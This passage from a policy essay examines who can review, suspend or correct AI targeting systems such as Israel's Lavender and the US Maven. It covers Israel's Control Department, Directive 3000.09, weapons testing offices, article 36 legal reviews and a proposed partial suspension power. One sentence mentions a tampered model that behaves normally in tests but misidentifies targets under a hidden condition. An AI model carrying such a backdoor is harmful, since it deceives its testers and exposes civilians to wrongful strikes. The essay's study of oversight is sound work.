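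This evidence is stronger than the Social Security success story because it has a proper comparison group and an outside court to judge the results. One of the researchers, David Ames, had also run the board's quality office, so he had no obvious reason to belittle its work. The researchers conclude that the board used the programme mainly to appear accurate to Congress and other overseers.

The lawyers were correcting individual drafts, which is case review of a sample, so the finding does not count directly against system review. But it points to a risk in any review whose overseers look only at the agency's own accuracy figures. The Israeli army's reported test of Lavender had the same weakness.

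An army could run a similar experiment by sending a random half of its nominations to a dissent office and later comparing the two halves. Unlike the veterans' board, it would have no court to say which decisions were wrong.

### What the reviewers needed

The clearest requirement in these cases is access to records. The surveillance court missed the bundles because nobody had told it how the equipment worked, and the Appeals Council could not act on what its members knew until it had data. Outsiders have even less access. ODNI (2025) published one of the twice-yearly compliance assessments in July 2025, more than two and a half years after the period it covered. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to disclose records of Section 702 violations, but *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the department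 was still withholding some a month later.

System review also relied on evidence from case review. Bates could estimate the number of domestic messages because NSA staff had examined a sample by hand. People reading individual files produced the data on disability hearings and discovered that an analyst had searched for 19,000 donors. An army that replaced case review with system review would soon lose the information its system reviewers need.

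Someone also needs a reason to object and a right to be heard. The outside lawyers have this role in the surveillance court. No lawyer argues for the agency at disability hearings, but applicants and their representatives can challenge a refusal in court, and over the years they persuaded judges to demand better explanations. The courts also allowed large class actions, which forced the agency to decide many claims again. This resembles re-examining every name that was put on a target list because of a faulty signature.

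The objection then has to reach a body with the power to refuse. The surveillance court could withhold permission for a whole programme, and the NSA gave up a type of collection to regain that permission. The veterans' board, by contrast, was checking its own work. This supports Green's view that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. But the court's record suggests that requiring approval is not enough, since the court approved the surveillance programme for years while serious violations continued. Ames and colleagues similarly call for combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management.

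### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A wrong decision about benefits can do great harm, but the applicant can appeal and the agency can pay what it owes. The government can delete messages it should not have collected. Nobody can reverse a strike, so much of what made review work in these cases would come too late. The Justice Department checks surveillance targets after the agency has chosen them, but the same check on a target list would have to come before the attack.

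The delays are just as serious. The court did not notice the bundled messages for at least three years, and the FBI's improper searches continued for several years after a judge condemned them. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly produced its 37,000 names within six weeks.

The people at risk also differ. Most of the pressure to reform Section 702 came from Americans who feared for their own privacy and who have votes, lawyers and constitutional rights. Foreigners, the law's only official targets, featured much less in the 2026 debate. People on an enemy's target list have even less influence, so an army would probably face weaker demands to appoint someone to speak for them.

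Finally, refusing permission is easier when delay does little harm. The government could do without the new drug certification for seven weeks while it rewrote its rules. In Gaza, a pause of that length would have covered the whole period when Lavender reportedly produced its list. It would have protected people the system had wrongly named, but also delayed attacks on the fighters it had named correctly. An army could avoid much of this trade-off by submitting its data, signatures and thresholds for approval before a war.

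## Who can stop or change a targeting system today

A general can switch off a targeting system with one order, but generals also want the targets it produces. Most of the offices that look for faults in military software can only report them. Since 2023, Israel and the United States have changed several of these offices while adopting tools that leave less time to object.

### The enlarged Control Department

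After Aman's leaders set aside the Control Department's warnings in September 2023, the army decided to strengthen the department. In early 2025, All Israel News reported that the army was extending the department's authority beyond the Research Division to every unit in Aman and promoting the department's head to brigadier general, the same rank as Aman's other top officers.

Read literally, "every unit" includes Unit 8200, whose head of AI gave the lecture on finding suspects, so the department could ask for training data, inputs and thresholds. However, no public account describes the department reviewing how targets are produced, and the reports present its expansion as a remedy for the missed attack. The department may have the right to examine a system like Lavender but may never have used it.

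Some of the army's AI work is done outside Aman. The Jerusalem Post describes a new AI Division in the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, which runs the army's computers and communications. The division's known projects concern air defence, training exercises and procurement, but it aims to take part in AI work across the army. One of its officers expects AI to move into detection and warning. If the division supplied part of a nominating system, the Control Department would have no reported authority over that part.

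The head of a devil's advocate office would also be arguing with an officer of equal rank, as Kashi did with the navy. A brigadier general leads each of the C4I directorate's five divisions, under a major general, according to The Times of Israel's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate*.

Higher rank should still help inside Aman, because a brigadier general is harder to silence than a captain. In her chapter for Maarachot, Shapira warns of silencing and aggression towards people with unusual opinions.

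Whether the change will last is less certain. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, counts five official panels since 1963 that examined how Israel organises its intelligence. Several wanted to move political analysis away from Aman or give the prime minister a separate adviser. Little changed, which Roll attributes mainly to inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest. Aman has less reason to resist a bigger Control Department, because the department is part of Aman. But the army also created the department in response to a disaster, and later let it shrink to two officers.

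### Faster fire

While the army was strengthening its dissent office, it was also speeding up its attacks. Ben Kimon's *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (2026) describes forward intelligence centres that now work among the fighting units. The army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and introduced tools that greatly shorten the time between identifying a target and directing fire at it.

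The extra officers could improve the checks. Brigades now have their own specialists in agents' reports, imagery, intercepted signals and public sources, so an analyst who doubts a phone record may be able to compare it with other sources. But the centres process information before commanders receive it, so that commanders don't get more data than they can handle. A commander who receives a finished target sees less of the evidence behind it, and a mistake in processing can reach several battalions at once.

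According to Israel National News, officials in Aman say that technology alone will not prevent the next failure, and that officers also need to be constantly sceptical and willing to listen to junior soldiers. Neither report mentions a procedure that would let a sceptical junior soldier delay an attack. Davidi argues in Maarachot that the line between collecting and analysing intelligence has faded in Aman, so a soldier who found a bad record might also struggle to find out who was responsible for it.

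### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks targets a person has selected. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

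A system that only nominates targets falls outside these categories. If Maven recommends a building and an officer approves a missile strike on it, the missile may be a semi-autonomous weapon, but Maven is not a weapon under the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, conclude that the policy does not cover software that analyses intelligence or generates target recommendations. They attribute this to a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still makes the decision. By that reasoning, the system is exempt from the directive's review even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on a name.

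In June, President Trump ordered a new version through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The memorandum mostly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires testing and calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department would start implementing policy before thinking through the consequences.

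Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A small change in wording could still have a large effect. The House Armed Services Committee proposed guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the development of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The proposal would bring Maven under the policy, though the Pentagon would still write the guidelines.

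The Senate committee's version is more specific. It would require ways for operators to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a central store of failures and near misses. A dissent office would need these records to trace shared errors. The House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents, in the same part of its bill as a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

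Both committees wrote their versions in June, and neither version is law. The later text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December.

Last year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The act also declares targeting an "inherently governmental" function, a legal term for work that the government may not hand over to contractors. An officer who approves a contractor's list after a brief look could probably satisfy that rule too.

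### Testers and accreditors

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the position in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own purchases. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress and has a legal right to see test data, which makes the office more independent than the Control Department.

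In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work duplicated testing done elsewhere. Liang reports that the Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, but the Senate committee wants it to check that AI systems work against enemies who adapt. If each test needs as many people as before, half the staff can run half as many tests, even without this extra work.

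A March memo made Maven a "program of record", a formal programme with stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Such programmes usually have more formal requirements, which may include independent testing, but they are also harder to cancel. Every American combatant command already uses Maven, so an error in it could affect all of them, and switching it off could disrupt them all.

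In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for imagery against a common standard. An accreditor could measure a weakness such as Maven's in bad weather and warn users about it. But the database listed the school in Minab as a naval facility, so accreditation would not have saved it even if the model had recognised every building perfectly. The agency had also taken over Maven's imagery work in 2023, so it was setting standards for a type of software that it ran itself.

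Congress has added a Pentagon-wide team to assess AI models. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for AI provisions in the 2026 defence act, expects the team's assessment requirements to set "crucial precedents". Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, because the team still has to develop its standard method. They also warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misidentifies targets only under a particular condition. Certifying the model before deployment would offer little protection against that, so testers would need to keep sampling the targets it nominates in use.

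Suppliers can also seek limits on how their systems are used. Liang reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The White House memorandum now tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on.

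### Is a nominating system a weapon?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol also requires member states that develop, buy or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. States don't have to publish the answers.

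The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Israel is not a party either, so any duty to conduct such reviews would have to come from customary law or its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether article 36 has become customary law.

There is also disagreement about whether the legal review of new weapons covers software that only suggests targets. On the narrow reading, a weapon is something that does damage, and software that suggests targets is more like a map. If everything that informs an attack counted, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts too. On the broad reading, "means or method" must cover more than "weapon" does. An army that uses software to select which few thousand people, out of more than two million, its analysts will consider has therefore adopted a new method of fighting, even if it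 fires the same missiles as before.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways take the broad reading and want mandatory legal reviews for systems that recommend targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, supports part of their case. It argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. CSIS wants the American military to build such software into its training and tactics, so it has no obvious motive to stretch the definition to get more legal review. But its description fits a system that decides on strikes itself more closely than one that leaves approval to an officer.

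The broad reading seems more sensible. A missile that nobody can aim and a signature that cannot tell fighters from rescue workers create the same legal problem, because both expose civilians to attack along with fighters. States could limit the duty to software that singles out particular people or objects, so that they would not have to review weather forecasts.

Even then, an article 36 review would catch only some faults. Lawyers review a system before an army adopts it, but commanders can lower the threshold or widen the definition of a militant the next day. A review of Lavender at a strict setting would have revealed little about the looser settings that officers later described. A state could close this gap only by treating every important change of settings as a new method of warfare. Lawyers might also have approved Maven in good faith without asking whether a building in Minab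 had become a school, since a system can be lawful in general and still contain an outdated record.

### Power without independence

The table compares the main reviewing bodies with a commander who uses the system. Several entries are judgements, because neither country publishes much about how these bodies work.

| Body | Access to data | Technical skill | Independence | Route to senior readers | Power to suspend |
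|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Department (Israel) | All Aman units on paper; no sign that it uses this for targeting | Limited, by Treger's account | Part of Aman, with its own brigadier general | Director of Military Intelligence and other decision makers | None reported |
| Senior officials under Directive 3000.09 | Good for the weapons it covers | Depends on their staff | Low, as they help run the Pentagon | They are the senior readers | Can refuse approval, but not for systems that only nominate |
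| Operational test office | A legal right to test data | High, but with half the staff | Fairly high | Defence secretary and Congress | None; a bad report can delay a major purchase |
| Geospatial agency's accreditors | Imagery models | High | Moderate, as the agency also runs such models | Heads of intelligence agencies | Can withhold accreditation; no public rule obliges commanders to stop |
| New model-assessment team | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Part of the Pentagon | Pentagon leaders | Not yet clear |
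| Lawyers who review weapons | Whatever the developers give them | Mostly legal | Work for the military | Officials who approve purchases | Can block adoption, if the system counts as a weapon or method |
| Commander using the system | Results, and often little about how the system reached them | Varies | None | Direct | Immediate, within the command |

The test office is the most independent of these bodies, but it can't suspend anything. The commander can stop the system at once but relies on it for targets. Judging by the changes to Maven, the people who run a system can fix it quickly when they want to, but those changes came only after the children had died in the Minab strike.

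### Whether reviewers should have a veto

Supporters of giving devil's advocate offices strong powers can cite warnings that commanders set aside before the Hamas attack and, according to CNN's sources, before Minab. The American surveillance court had more effect because it could withhold its approval.

Waiting for a commander to agree also lets mistaken attacks continue. Suppose an army attacks 340 targets a day, roughly the American average in the first weeks of the war in Iran, and one shared error put 3% of them on the list. About ten attacks a day would hit the wrong people or buildings. After finding the error, the army would make about ten more of these attacks if a reviewer could suspend the faulty signature within a day, and about 143 if persuading the commander took two weeks.

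Commanders reply that a delay can kill people too. Ben Kimon describes speed as critical against an enemy who disappears from view. A fighter who escapes because a reviewer paused an attack may fire a rocket the next morning, and the reviewer would not have to answer for it. The White House memorandum holds commanders accountable for how their units use AI, and it is hard to hold them accountable for a battle that someone else can halt.

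Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has argued that the necessary veto already exists. In a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He is right about who has the authority, but his statement is less reassuring about how they use it, since officers in his own command prepared the strike on the school.

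The commanders have a better argument, that they would not have enough staff to work without the software. Maven reportedly lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, and if a reviewer switched it off, those 20 would be too few to go back to the old method. The more staff an army saves with such software, the more damage a suspension does and the harder it is to order one. An army could reduce this risk by keeping some analysts trained to work without the software, though it would then save less.

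Reviewers will also raise false alarms. Nobody knows how often a dissent office's objections to a nominating system would be correct, and an office that suspended the system ten times and found only three real faults would soon lose its power. An enemy who learned what triggered a suspension could also try to cause one by planting evidence.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, formerly the US Air Force's chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight". He expects the hard part to be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve. Clark's comments to the magazine suggest a reason not to loosen them. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other as they work, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its recommendation. If he is right, the software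 has removed some of the old checks, and a power to suspend it would partly replace them.

The commanders object mainly to stopping everything. A reviewer could instead have the power to suspend only the nominations that depend on a suspected fault, for a few days, with an exception for attacks in immediate self-defence. If the fault affected 3% of 1,000 daily nominations, the army would set aside 30 and continue with the other 970. If each of the 30 took two hours to check, eight analysts could finish the same day. A commander who disagreed could overrule the suspension by giving his reasons in writing to the defence minister, who would then share the responsibility.

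This works only if the army can tell which nominations depend on the fault, and it would need records like those in the Senate committee's bill to do so. Without them, the reviewer would have to choose between stopping the whole system and letting it run. In Israel, the chief of the general staff or the government would also have to grant the power, because the air force and the regional commands carry out the attacks and do not answer to the head of Aman.
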